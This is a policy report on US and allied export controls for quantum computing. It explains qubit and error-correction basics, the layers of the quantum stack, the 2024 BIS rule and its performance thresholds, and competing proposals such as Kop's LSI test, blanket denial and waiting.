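# Export controls on quantum computing by layer and capability: the case for them, the objections and the evidence

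## Quantum computers and how export controls work

A quantum computer calculates with the quantum states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits, whereas an ordinary computer uses switches that are either on or off. A big enough quantum computer could solve a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers, that would take an ordinary computer impractically long. An export control legally requires people to get a government's permission before sending particular goods, software or know-how abroad. Since 2024 the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and other suppliers have put such controls on quantum computers and on much of what goes into them, from purified silicon to refrigerators. People who accept that some control makes sense disagree about whether a government should try to keep a rival state out of the field altogether,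 or go through the machine layer by layer and restrict only the most important items above some level of performance.

### Qubits, errors and error correction

A bit is 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can also be in a superposition of both, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Several qubits can become entangled, meaning that no list of their separate states describes them fully, and a general state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, or some 18 petabytes of memory on an ordinary computer. Quantum computers are faster only at some tasks. Measuring n qubits returns only n ordinary bits, so an algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel out before measurement, and researchers know how to do that for a fairly short list of problems.

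A quantum program is a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits at a time. The standard two-qubit gate is the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit if the other is 1. Gates of this kind create entanglement. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (Krelina 2025), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses their accuracy to compare types of hardware. The algorithms that worry governments need billions of gates, and quantum gates fail far more often than transistors do. If each gate fails one time in a thousand, a program of 1,000 gates runs without error about 37 per cent of the time, and a program of 10,000 gates does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

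Error correction closes that gap but requires much more hardware. Engineers encode one reliable logical qubit in many physical qubits, and repeatedly measure some of them to locate errors without disturbing the stored data. In the surface code, the best-studied scheme, a logical qubit of "distance" d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits. Its error rate falls roughly as (p/p*)^((d + 1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p* is a threshold of about 1 per cent. If p is one in a thousand, 241 physical qubits (d = 11) give a logical error rate of around one in a million, and 881 (d = 21) give around one in a hundred billion. If p is above the threshold, adding qubits increases the logical error rate.

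A raw qubit count is a poor guide to what a machine can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), took the same view in its rule on quantum computers. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) combines the number of connected, working qubits with the error rate of the controlled-NOT gate, starting at 34 qubits.

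### The layers of a working machine

The quantum stack is the set of layers that make up a working quantum computer: materials, fabrication tools, cooling and the rest of the operating environment, control electronics, the processor, and finally software and remote access. A superconducting machine, the kind Google and IBM build, is a convenient example because it depends on every layer.

A superconducting quantum chip starts as a wafer of silicon or sapphire with a thin film of metal, usually aluminium, niobium or tantalum. Engineers pattern the film into circuits with tools much like those in an ordinary chip plant. Each circuit is a qubit and contains at least one Josephson junction, which is two pieces of superconductor separated by an oxide barrier a nanometre or two thick. Testing is slow because the circuits work only when very cold, so each batch has to be cooled first. A cryogenic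 wafer prober, which tests devices on the wafer at low temperature, removes much of this delay from development. BIS gave this time saving as its reason for controlling the tool.

These qubits must be kept extremely cold to work reliably. Engineers drive them with microwaves at around 5 gigahertz, and the energy of one photon at that frequency corresponds to a temperature of about 0.24 kelvin. Anywhere near that temperature, stray heat flips the qubits at random. At 20 thousandths of a kelvin, the chance of a flip is, in principle, a few in a million. To get that cold, operators use a dilution refrigerator, in which a mechanical cooler reaches about 4 kelvin and a circulating mixture of helium-3 and helium-4 provides the remaining cooling.

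Racks of electronics at room temperature generate the microwave pulses and send them down cables into the refrigerator. The signal that comes back is so faint that the first amplifier has to be kept cold as well. BIS described the cabling as a significant barrier to larger machines, because every added qubit needs more of it and every cable lets in heat and adds delay. Moving the control chips inside the refrigerator would address this, but ordinary chips have a lower limit of about −40 °C, and designers are still developing ones that work at 4 kelvin or below. Software calibrates the qubits, turns an algorithm into pulses and works out from the error checks what has gone wrong. Most users run their jobs on the machine over the internet.

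Other types of quantum computer need different equipment. Trapped-ion machines hold charged atoms in a vacuum with electric fields, while neutral-atom machines hold uncharged atoms in tightly focused laser beams. Both need very good vacuum chambers, extremely stable lasers, and optics and cameras to steer the light and read out the atoms. Neither needs a dilution refrigerator, though some builders cool the ion trap to a few kelvin. Machines that use electron spins in silicon do need deep cooling. They also need silicon with nearly all of the isotope silicon-29 removed, because its nuclear spin disturbs the qubits. Photonic machines, which compute with particles of light, may be able to run at room temperature.

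Nobody knows which type of quantum computer will become dominant. In mid-2025 Krelina judged superconducting machines the most mature, with hundreds of reliable qubits compared with about ten for silicon spins. But Krelina noted that spin qubits had improved faster, and thought it plausible that several types would coexist. This uncertainty matters for export policy because a ban on refrigerators would badly hurt a superconducting programme but barely affect an ion or neutral-atom one.

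### Why governments care

The first concern is that quantum computers could break codes. Much of the world's encrypted traffic relies on public-key methods such as RSA, which are safe only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers or solve a few related problems. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that does both efficiently. No existing machine can run it at the scale needed to break this encryption. But an intelligence service can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them if such a machine is built, a practice Krelina describes that is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Secrets that must be kept for many years are therefore already at some risk.

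The US government takes the code-breaking threat seriously enough to have set deadlines for replacing its own encryption. On 22 June 2026 President Trump signed two orders on quantum technology, according to *President Trump Signs 2 Quantum Executive Orders* (Stimers, 2026), a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight. Executive Order 14412 speeds up the federal move to post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand a quantum computer). The most sensitive federal systems must use the new methods for agreeing keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031, according to the specialist news site PostQuantum (2026). If the migration succeeds everywhere, the code-breaking case for controls will apply only to messages that someone has already recorded and to systems whose owners migrated late.

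A less dramatic reason is simulation. Molecules and materials are quantum systems, and a good quantum computer should be able to model some that ordinary computers can't. A weapons laboratory working on alloys, propellants or sensors would want this ability for the same reasons as a chemical company, so civilian and military uses are very hard to separate. Krelina expects attempts to separate them fully to fail. As of July 2025, the same primer found no conclusive case of a quantum computer beating ordinary ones on a practically useful problem, and estimated that the first was perhaps one to three years away.

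BIS gave neither reason when it wrote its rule. In the rule's preamble, it justified controls on metal 3D printers by pointing to aircraft and missile parts, but for quantum computers it wrote only that the listed performance "represents a high level of technological sophistication". This leaves unclear which danger the limit is meant to address, and a limit based on sophistication may differ from one based on the ability to break codes.

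### How an export control works

Under *General Prohibitions*, the part of BIS's regulations that sets out what is forbidden, American exporters need a licence only when the regulations specifically require one. They usually need one because an item is on the Commerce Control List, which BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* divides into commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means know-how, such as drawings or process recipes, which an engineer can export by email. US law also treats the release of controlled know-how to a foreign national in the United States as an export, called a "deemed export".

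Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 4A906 for quantum computers. The 4 stands for computers, the A for equipment and components (B is for test and production tools, C for materials, D for software, E for technology), and the last three digits indicate the reason for control and the entry's place in the sequence. An exporter first works out which entry, if any, describes the item, often by comparing its performance with a number in the entry. The exporter then checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination and whether a licence exception applies. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to ship under stated conditions without applying for a licence.

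If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a license and officials decide under a published review policy. "Presumption of approval" means they approve unless something looks wrong, "presumption of denial" means they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, and "case by case" means they start with no presumption either way. According to BIS, reviewers generally look at the kind and quantity of goods, their military and civilian uses, the end user, the intended use, and whether the buyer could freely get the same item or a comparable one abroad. American reviewers therefore already consider the availability of substitutes, which is central to the argument for layer-by-layer control, though they do so one application at a time.

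Lists of named buyers supplement the control list. Exports to a firm or university on the US Entity List need a licence, even for many items that could otherwise go to its country freely. However, listed buyers can hide behind other names. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes how the American company Cadence Design Systems sold chip-design software and hardware to a Chinese customer that was an alias of the listed National University of Defense Technology. Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule within two months, during trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension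 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

American controls also apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and, in some cases, to foreign products made with American technology. Miller & Chevalier report that in June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and software in plants that relied on equipment derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that the end users were Huawei or its affiliates.

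### From the Wassenaar Arrangement to matching national lists

For most dual-use goods, the American control list copies the one agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime founded in 1996 that has 42 member states. The members agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, and each member then writes them into its own law. Russia is a member, so any new entry needs its consent. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, it has been one of the states that the other members most want to keep the technology from, and the members have agreed on few significant additions.

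In September 2024 BIS acknowledged that "the relevant multilateral regime" had not adopted the controls on quantum items, and said the United States would keep seeking their inclusion, as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires. BIS did not say why the regime had not adopted them; the usual explanation is that doing so requires Russia's consent.

To avoid a Russian veto, officials from supplier states worked out technical descriptions in talks outside the regime. Each government then added very similar entries to its national list. Spain did so in 2023, and France, the United Kingdom and Canada followed in 2024, before the United States. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), the press release for the American rule, refers to "broad technical agreement" among partners. This method is quick, but it leaves the states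 without a common text, so their lists match only as long as each government keeps its own consistent with the others.

### The US rule of 6 September 2024

BIS issued its version as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. It created 18 new entries, eleven of them wholly or partly for quantum items, and the rest for chipmaking, metal 3D printing and heat-resistant coatings. The new entries carry numbers from 900 to 979, a range BIS set aside for "plurilateral" controls, those that a group of states shares outside a formal regime. Sorted by layer, the quantum entries look like this:

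| Layer | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 3C907, 3C908, 3C909 | Silicon and germanium enriched in isotopes without nuclear spin, as grown layers, chemical compounds or solids |
| Fabrication and test tools | 3B904 | Certain cryogenic wafer probers |
| Cooling | 3A904 | Powerful cryogenic cooling systems and some of their components |
| Control electronics | 3A901, 4A906.c | Chips and amplifiers for very low temperatures; control and measurement devices specially designed for a listed computer |
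| Processor and whole machine | 4A906.a, 4A906.b | Quantum computers above the performance limits, and qubit devices specially designed for them |
| Software and know-how | 3D901, 4D906, 3E901, 4E906 | Software and technology for developing or producing many of the items above |
| Remote access | none | |

The list focuses more on machines that run at very low temperatures. None of the new entries specifically covers lasers or vacuum chambers, although older parts of the control list cover some lasers. The 2024 rule affects builders of ion or neutral-atom computers mainly through entry 4A906, which applies once the computer, or a part specially designed for it, performs well enough to be covered.

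BIS requires a licence for everything in the table, whatever the destination. Ordinary national-security controls, by contrast, exempt at least Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and often a much longer list of partners. Under the new requirement, allies get relief through a separate licence exception for countries that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS also gave two legal grounds, national security and regional stability, although one is normally enough, because the entries were not based on a multilateral regime. It expected the whole package, including the controls on chips and printers, to result in about 800 extra filings.

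The regulations sort countries into groups, and the treatment of an application depends on the destination's group. Officials presume approval for group A:1, broadly the American allies within Wassenaar. They presume denial for groups D:1 (countries of national-security concern) and D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), and China is in both. For every other destination, they review case by case the risk that the item would add to the military potential of a D:1 or D:5 country or destabilise its region.

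The presumption of denial is stricter than it may sound. BIS has a general policy of approving sales of ordinary national-security items to China when both the buyer and the use are civilian. The quantum entries have no such allowance, and where two policies overlap, officials apply the stricter one. The American system therefore restricts only selected items, but for those items the destination almost entirely determines the outcome. An exporter can send a refrigerator or a computer below the limits to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence under these entries, but would almost certainly be refused a licence for one just above them, whatever the intended use.

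### Changes since 2024 and Executive Order 14413

Comments on the rule closed on 5 November 2024. More than two years after publication, BIS appears not to have issued a final version, and the interim rule remains law. *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's running edition of the regulations, still included the worldwide licence requirement in June 2026. The rule has had small amendments. The text in force in April 2026 extends the presumption of approval from group A:1 to two more groups of friendly countries, A:5 and A:6. Group A:6 includes Israel, Singapore and Taiwan. Miller & Chevalier, in a review of BIS's notable actions between January 2025 and June 2026, list no change to the quantum entries and describe the agency as "relatively inactive" for most of that time.

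A larger change may be coming. In early June 2026 BIS sent the White House budget office an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). Its legal basis is the part of the 2018 act on emerging technologies, and the government's list of those includes quantum technology. The official description is too vague to show whether the rule covers quantum items, and no rule under that title seems to have come out since. BIS published a major rule in November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but according to its summary, it concerns advanced chips and the data centres that rent them out.

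The other order of 22 June 2026 is Executive Order 14413, White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). Most of it is about developing sensors, a workforce, domestic suppliers and a large quantum computer for science. It does not change any control-list entry or instruct BIS to change one. It directs the president's science and national security advisers to ensure that security controls are "robust and balanced" and do not unduly burden American innovation. The Secretaries of State and Commerce are to keep "countries of concern" from acquiring critical quantum-enabling technologies, for example by harmonising export controls with allies. The wording suggests a focus on the lower layers, the components and tools, at least as much as on finished computers.

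Two of the order's tasks are relevant to performance limits. The Secretary of Energy has 180 days to set up a national centre for measuring what quantum computers can do, which regulators would need in order to write limits in terms of capability. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War have a year to report on what the growing scale of commercial machines means for national security. The US government set its limits in 2024, before it ordered this assessment in 2026. The report on harmonising controls with allies is due on 19 December 2026.

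## The proposal to control by layer and capability, and its rivals

The American rule of 2024 covers almost every layer of the quantum stack. A government could produce such a list simply by listing the parts of a quantum computer, without asking which ones a rival would struggle to replace. Under stack-aware control, officials start with that question. They decide whether to restrict exports at each layer according to how much the layer matters and how easily a buyer could replace it. They then set a capability threshold, a measurable level of performance below which exports are not restricted.

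An item belongs on such a list only if it meets four conditions. First, the government can name a capability it wants to keep from a rival. Second, the rival needs the item to get that capability. Third, the rival can't buy or build a good enough substitute in the time that matters. Fourth, officials can set a limit that leaves less capable versions of the item free to trade. If officials ignore the third condition, they will list goods the rival can get elsewhere, and if they set the limit too low, they will restrict ordinary laboratory equipment.

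Suppose a Chinese buyer wants a dilution refrigerator. A modest model is good enough for ordinary low-temperature physics, while a powerful one could cool a large quantum processor. Four approaches that are easy to confuse would treat the sale differently:

| Approach | Modest model, unlisted university | Powerful model, unlisted university | Modest model, listed institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket denial of the country | Refused | Refused | Refused |
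| Control of named buyers | Free | Free | Licence needed |
| Long list covering every layer | Depends on where the limit happens to be | Licence needed | Depends on where the limit happens to be |
| Stack-aware control with a threshold | Free | Licence needed, if the buyer can't easily replace it | Free |

Governments can combine these approaches, and the United States does. In May 2024 the Commerce Department added 37 Chinese organisations to the Entity List, 22 of them for advancing China's quantum technology (Huber 2024, *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here*). They include the University of Science and Technology of China and the Institute of Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which both do much research outside the quantum field. A performance limit makes little difference to these buyers, because officials apply a presumption of denial to items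 below it too.

### Kop's LSI test

The fullest version of the proposal is a legal test. In *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security*, Kop (2026) argues that any restriction on quantum technology should be the least trade-restrictive measure that achieves its goal, sufficient to reduce a material security threat, and designed to preserve innovation. The "LSI test" is named after the initials of these three conditions. In a shorter essay, *Quantum Needs a Smarter Legal Control Plane*, Kop reduces the matter to whether a government is using the narrowest tool that works.

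Under this test, officials should pick the least restrictive measure that would stop the threat. If no measure would stop it, the test doesn't support imposing one. Kop accepts this for technologies in which rivals catch up easily, such as algorithms, and recommends that governments focus on faster adoption there. Strict export controls suit technologies in which catching up takes unwritten know-how and complicated supply chains.

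Officials would apply the test in three steps. First, they would state the specific capability risk. Second, they would choose the least trade-restrictive measure that still stops it, such as a contract term, a technical standard, investment screening or an export licence. Third, they would attach a means of verification and an expiry date. For code-breaking, they might name the ability to run Shor's algorithm against present-day encryption, require export licences for machines above a certain number of logical qubits, have an independent laboratory check that number, and let the control lapse once the vulnerable encryption is no longer in use.

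Kop would also make agencies publish a short statement for each measure that identifies the capability at issue and explains why no narrower tool would do, how the measure protects open science, and what would lead the agency to relax or end it. BIS would have had trouble writing one in 2024 for its limit on quantum computers, because it named no capability risk and set no expiry date.

To decide which technologies suit export controls at all, Kop borrows two dimensions from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe devised them in 2023 to explain when rival states can agree on arms control. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is used throughout the economy,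 close inspection reveals too much. Agreements are very hard to reach when both are true.

Kop applies the idea to export policy. Common standards are the better tool when military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, as with post-quantum encryption. Traditional export controls remain workable when military uses stand out and civilian industry has little stake, and Kop's examples include "specialized cryogenics". That example is doubtful, since the same model of refrigerator can cool a physics experiment or a code-breaking machine. Quantum computers fit neither case, because their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart but few organisations own one. The framework therefore doesn't make clear which tool suits the item that worries governments most.

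In 2021 Kop and Mark Brongersma proposed a possible security exception for the whole quantum field under Article 73 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. A footnote in the 2026 article revises this in favour of "more granular, capability-specific measures". Kop's position on China, however, has become more restrictive. Kop (2025), in *Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI*, called for a "recoupling" of the United States and China and warned that unilateral controls might make China more self-sufficient. The 2026 article instead recommends "deterrence by denial".

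Trade law may not require governments to be this selective. According to The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls*, the legal scholars Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su argue that WTO security exceptions let countries control a technology because of its potential military uses. Kop reads the WTO's case law as stricter, requiring good faith, necessity and proportionality. If Svetlicinii and Su are right, governments that applied the LSI test would be doing so by choice.

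### Four premises

Kop doesn't set the argument out this way, but it depends on four premises:

1. Layers differ in how easily a rival can replace them.
2. Officials can write a control that catches the dangerous capability and spares the rest.
3. Narrow controls cost less than broad ones.
4. Authorities can keep the limits up to date and enforce them.

There is decent evidence that some layers are easier to control than others. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* reports an analysis by Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. Only a handful of firms, mostly in allied countries, make dilution refrigerators on an industrial scale. Many lasers, photonic parts and control electronics have more suppliers, and Cho and Shagina expect controls on these to add cost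 and delay but not to stop a determined buyer.

The main objection is that controls make components easier to replace over time, because they give buyers a reason to find substitutes and give local suppliers a captive market. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank, argues that controls pushed leading Chinese laboratories and start-ups to work closely with domestic suppliers. One researcher in China told Huber that for most components a substitute takes only "a couple of smart PhDs and a few years". To settle this, one would need to find out whether Chinese firms replaced controlled parts faster than parts they could still import. A prototype should count as a replacement only once laboratories can buy it in quantity and rely on it.

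The value of controlling a layer also depends on which hardware type succeeds. Howell (2023), in *To Restrict, or Not to Restrict, That Is the Quantum Question*, counted at least twelve types under development, with very little overlap in their critical components. Suppose a rival could build a dangerous machine in eight years with superconducting qubits or in ten with neutral atoms. Denying it refrigerators would add five years to the superconducting route, but the rival could switch to neutral atoms and finish in ten, so the control would delay it by only two years. If neutral atoms were the faster route to begin with, the control would cause no delay.

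The premise about precision is weaker. Civilian and military uses of a powerful quantum computer are nearly impossible to separate, as Huber points out, so a threshold can sort machines by power but not by purpose. Kop suggests basing thresholds on logical qubits, gate accuracy and verified performance on actual algorithms. These measures are sensible for a whole computer but don't help much with a refrigerator or a laser, whose specifications give little indication of what the finished machine will compute.

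Officials could test a proposed limit against real machines before adopting it. Kop mentions public data on more than 200 quantum processors in 17 countries. Analysts could check which of these the limit would cover and how close each is to the capability it is meant to control. For code-breaking, any machine covered today is at most a precursor, so analysts would need to check whether the machines above the limit are closer to being able to break codes than those below it, or just bigger.

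Narrow controls probably do less economic harm than broad ones, but some of the harm doesn't depend on how many items need a licence. Every exporter with a product near the limit has to work out whether it needs a licence, and Huber notes that small quantum start-ups often lack the legal expertise. RUSI attributes the groundwork for a self-reliant Chinese supply chain to strong government support and to signs of American quantum controls as early as 2018, years before the current control-list entries existed. If those signs were enough to start China looking for substitutes, a narrow control may provoke nearly as much substitution as a broad one. Data on sales, licence delays and joint papers would help measure these effects, especially a comparison between Chinese institutes on the Entity List and similar ones that face only the item-based limits.

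The premise about updating the controls has the least support so far. BIS's quantum entries have barely changed since 2024, while the machines have kept improving. Under a fixed limit, hardware that was exceptional when officials wrote the rule becomes ordinary, so the control covers more machines without anyone deciding that it should.

Enforcement is a separate problem. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) describes a "critical gap" between controls as written and as enforced, and proposes closing it with a single body that has stronger powers and supply-chain tracking. Kop concedes that policymakers often lack current information about quantum progress and calls a shared index of national capabilities a precondition for any control regime. A government could show that it can keep controls current by revising its limits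 on schedule, publishing the reasons, and dropping at least one control that had stopped working.

Which alternative gains support can depend on which premise fails. If rivals can replace nearly everything a government might restrict, controls of any breadth would achieve little. If civilian and military uses are inseparable, a government can stop the military uses only by stopping both, and the argument for broad denial starts from this point.

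### The case for denying the whole field

Supporters of broad denial might cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its 2025 report called for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. According to Kop, the report also recommended moving from a "presumption of denial" to a "policy of denial" for mission-critical quantum technologies. Under a policy of denial, regulators would rarely approve an export, even for a strong reason.

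Contemporary accounts don't support that reading. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) connects the change in licensing policy to chips for artificial intelligence. MLex (2025) likewise reports that the Commission recommended research and development for quantum technology and tighter oversight for advanced chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*, a law firm's summary, describes the licensing change as covering exports "to China or a Chinese entity" and doesn't single out quantum technology. Kop seems to have merged the Commission's quantum goal with its advice on licensing.

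A November 2025 study by Joseph Federici, of the Commission's staff, supports the case more directly. As Kop summarises it, Federici found that China runs its quantum programme centrally and links research to military needs. According to the study, a lead in quantum technology is likely to bring lasting advantages in intelligence and precision targeting, and quantum sensors could make stealth aircraft and submarines easier to find. These findings don't show that denial would work, but they do imply greater harm if a government controls too little.

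There are four arguments for blanket denial. First, China's policy of "civil-military fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, so a Chinese university's promise of civilian use is worth little. Second, several hardware types might lead to a dangerous machine, so a government that blocks only one leaves the others open. Huber, who opposes broad controls, accepts that they would have to be widened to cut off every military pathway. Third, helping a rival learn to build the machine is a worse mistake than losing a sale, which only costs money, because the rival's knowledge can't be taken back. Fourth, officials would no longer have to set and revise thresholds, which they have done badly.

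Huber gives three reasons to doubt that this would preserve an American lead: the technology is at an early stage, its people and suppliers are international, and the United States isn't far enough ahead. About half of the papers from American institutions have foreign co-authors. Around half of the more than 400 quantum start-ups in a 2022 survey were founded outside the United States, and leading makers of lasers, refrigerators and amplifiers are in Europe. China is competitive in many types of quantum hardware and ahead in some areas of quantum communication. If the United States alone denied exports, it would mostly redirect orders to suppliers in other countries.

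Huber concludes that broad controls are unlikely to work for longer than about a decade. That is a serious problem if the goal is to keep the largest possible lead indefinitely. But a decade might be plenty if the goal is to delay a code-breaking machine until governments have replaced their encryption, since the American deadlines for the most sensitive federal systems fall in 2030 and 2031. Broad denial is much easier to defend as a temporary measure with allied support than as a permanent policy.

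Even temporary denial would make it harder for governments to judge how close the danger is, which they need to know to decide when denial can end. Its supporters tend to leave this out. Western researchers have told Huber that China's quantum sector is already a black box to them, and cutting contact would make it even harder to see into.

### The case for waiting

Howell, writing for Lawfare and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought in May 2023 that quantum export controls might become necessary but that it was too early for them. The article finds a serious weakness in each available design. Lists of named buyers can miss their subsidiaries. Controls on particular uses need very good intelligence, because peaceful and military work look alike. Limits on complete systems were hard to apply because few scalable machines existed and engineers hadn't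 agreed how to measure them. Controls on components might target the wrong type of hardware.

Early controls could cut American scientists off from good research and from their best view of Chinese progress, because China and the United States were each other's top collaborators in quantum research. They could also hurt American start-ups, many of which had no clear source of revenue. Howell therefore wanted the government to prepare by setting goals, mapping supply chains and funding better intelligence. A definitive American lead, or growing ties between American start-ups and Chinese state-linked ones, might then be a reason to impose controls.

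MERICS (2024), a German research institute on China, shared the worry about timing and observed that controls on specific technologies are harder to design in an emerging field like quantum. Huber's argument overlaps with Howell's, but Huber doesn't expect waiting to make broad controls a good idea. Huber instead suggests keeping some access to Chinese research and taking part in it, so that knowledge flows both ways.

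The less anyone knows about which hardware will win, the better waiting looks, and the winner is still uncertain. But suppliers keep exporting equipment in the meantime. Howell dismissed systems-level controls partly because existing machines were so small, citing China's claimed 24-qubit computer when useful work might take a million qubits. Small machines can also depend on imported equipment, though. MERICS notes that the Chinese company Origin Quantum used German equipment to build a 72-qubit superconducting computer. Later controls can't take back that equipment or the experience of using it. A government that waits for a definitive lead before acting may also find that the lead has shrunk.

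CNAS's *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026) has since done some of the work Howell said should come first. It maps the structure of quantum supply chains and their main vulnerabilities. Supplier governments introduced controls before that map existed. For them, waiting now would mean leaving gaps unfilled until there is evidence about their existing controls.

### "Anticipatory containment"

Cho and Shagina call governments' current approach "anticipatory containment". Export controls usually begin with mature products and later extend to tools and materials. According to The Quantum Insider's account of their argument, governments instead controlled nearly every layer of quantum computing before there was much of a commercial market. The aim is to slow rivals early while allowing enough scientific exchange for the field to keep advancing.

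There is a good argument for imposing controls early. A rival that has never run a large machine lacks practised engineers as well as parts, and both are easiest to withhold at the start. Some important equipment still has few suppliers, most of them in allied countries. Because the market is small, exporters would also lose fewer sales. If governments wait until the danger is plain, the rival might already have its own factories.

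This can look a lot like stack-aware control, because Cho and Shagina also say that governments concentrate on the few points where suppliers are scarce. Cho has also worked with Kop on the Quantum Criticality Index, a proposed score for ranking materials and components. But Kop's test requires officials to name a capability and show that the control would keep it from the rival before they act, while anticipatory containment requires only a reasonable suspicion that a layer will matter someday. The control then covers research equipment whose military value is still a guess.

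Cho and Shagina's own findings suggest that the head start may be short. Within two years of the first controls, Chinese organisations had begun making dilution refrigerators of their own design in factories. Cho and Shagina conclude that restrictions can delay competitors but can't secure leadership, and that governments have to keep their own specialist suppliers in business. Early controls can make that harder if they take away a small company's customers before others have appeared.

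### When selective controls add up to denial

Kop's own article shows how a selective policy can grow into a broad one. In the discussion of trade law, Kop writes that export controls should be "a scalpel, not a hammer". But a later chapter on strategy says that deterrence plausibly requires a "Policy of Denial" for enabling inputs, including cryogenics, specialised lasers, sensor-grade components and the related know-how. The aim is to slow China's work on code-breaking and sensing until the allies have replaced their encryption and built other defences.

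The LSI test allows some denial. Refusing to export an item may be the narrowest measure that works if the item is scarce, hard to replace and necessary for a dangerous capability. But Kop's choice of items doesn't always follow the test. The guide at the end of the article sorts technologies into green (open), amber (monitored) and red (denied by default). Cryo-coolers are amber, although the strategy chapter would deny cryogenics. Isotopically enriched silicon is red because it is supposedly hard to replace, but The Quantum Insider reports that Russia and China have some of the world's capacity to make silicon-28. Lasers have many suppliers, so denying them would often fail the test's requirement that a control be sufficient.

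Kop's proposal also shifts the burden of proof for items in the red zone. For most technologies, Kop wants the government to show that narrower tools fail before it turns to denial. In the red zone, refusal is the default and someone has to justify any exception. The effect of the controls therefore depends largely on who decides that an item is red, and on what evidence.

Kop favours controls on enabling inputs because every kind of quantum technology uses them, so restricting them is often more effective than banning finished machines. For the same reason, these controls are less selective, and better drafting won't fix that. Withholding a refrigerator can delay both a code-breaking programme and a university group studying new materials. Controls further up the supply chain may give a government more leverage, but they weaken its claim to be targeting a capability.

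Layer-by-layer controls amount to blanket denial when they leave a rival no practical way to build a useful machine. Blocking one irreplaceable input for each hardware type is enough, provided that suppliers everywhere withhold it. Thresholds low enough to catch the equipment needed for ordinary research have the same effect. Restrictions on buyers do too, if they stop the institutes that do most of a country's quantum work from getting items below the thresholds.

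By this standard, the American control list falls short of blanket denial, because it mainly covers machines that need deep cooling, and unlisted buyers can still get equipment below its limits. But the 22 organisations added to the Entity List in May 2024 for their quantum work face something close to blanket denial by American suppliers, regardless of an item's performance.

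## Performance limits for complete quantum computers

Export officials can't tell whether a computer is dangerous by looking at it, so control lists use a measurable quantity that should increase with the danger. For ordinary computers, the American list uses a single figure, "Adjusted Peak Performance", which is a weighted count of calculations per second. This kind of measure works if its limit separates the machines that can do what the government fears from those that can't.

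In entry 4A906, BIS uses two figures for quantum computers: the number of physical qubits, and the average error of the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate between neighbouring qubits. The more qubits a machine has, the less accurate it needs to be to require a licence:

| Physical qubits | Average C-NOT error at which a licence is needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 34 | None |
| 34 to 99 | 0.01 per cent or less |
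| 100 to 199 | 0.1 per cent or less |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2 per cent or less |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3 per cent or less |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4 per cent or less |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5 per cent or less |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6 per cent or less |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

The limits count only qubits that are "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". A qubit is fully controlled if the operator can calibrate it, set its starting state, apply gates to it and read it out. Qubits are connected if the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of them, either directly or through other qubits. A qubit is working if it does universal quantum computation "according to the system specifications", which seems to leave the standard partly to the manufacturer. The entry doesn't cover annealers, which are more specialised quantum computers that can have thousands of qubits but don't run programs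 made of gates.

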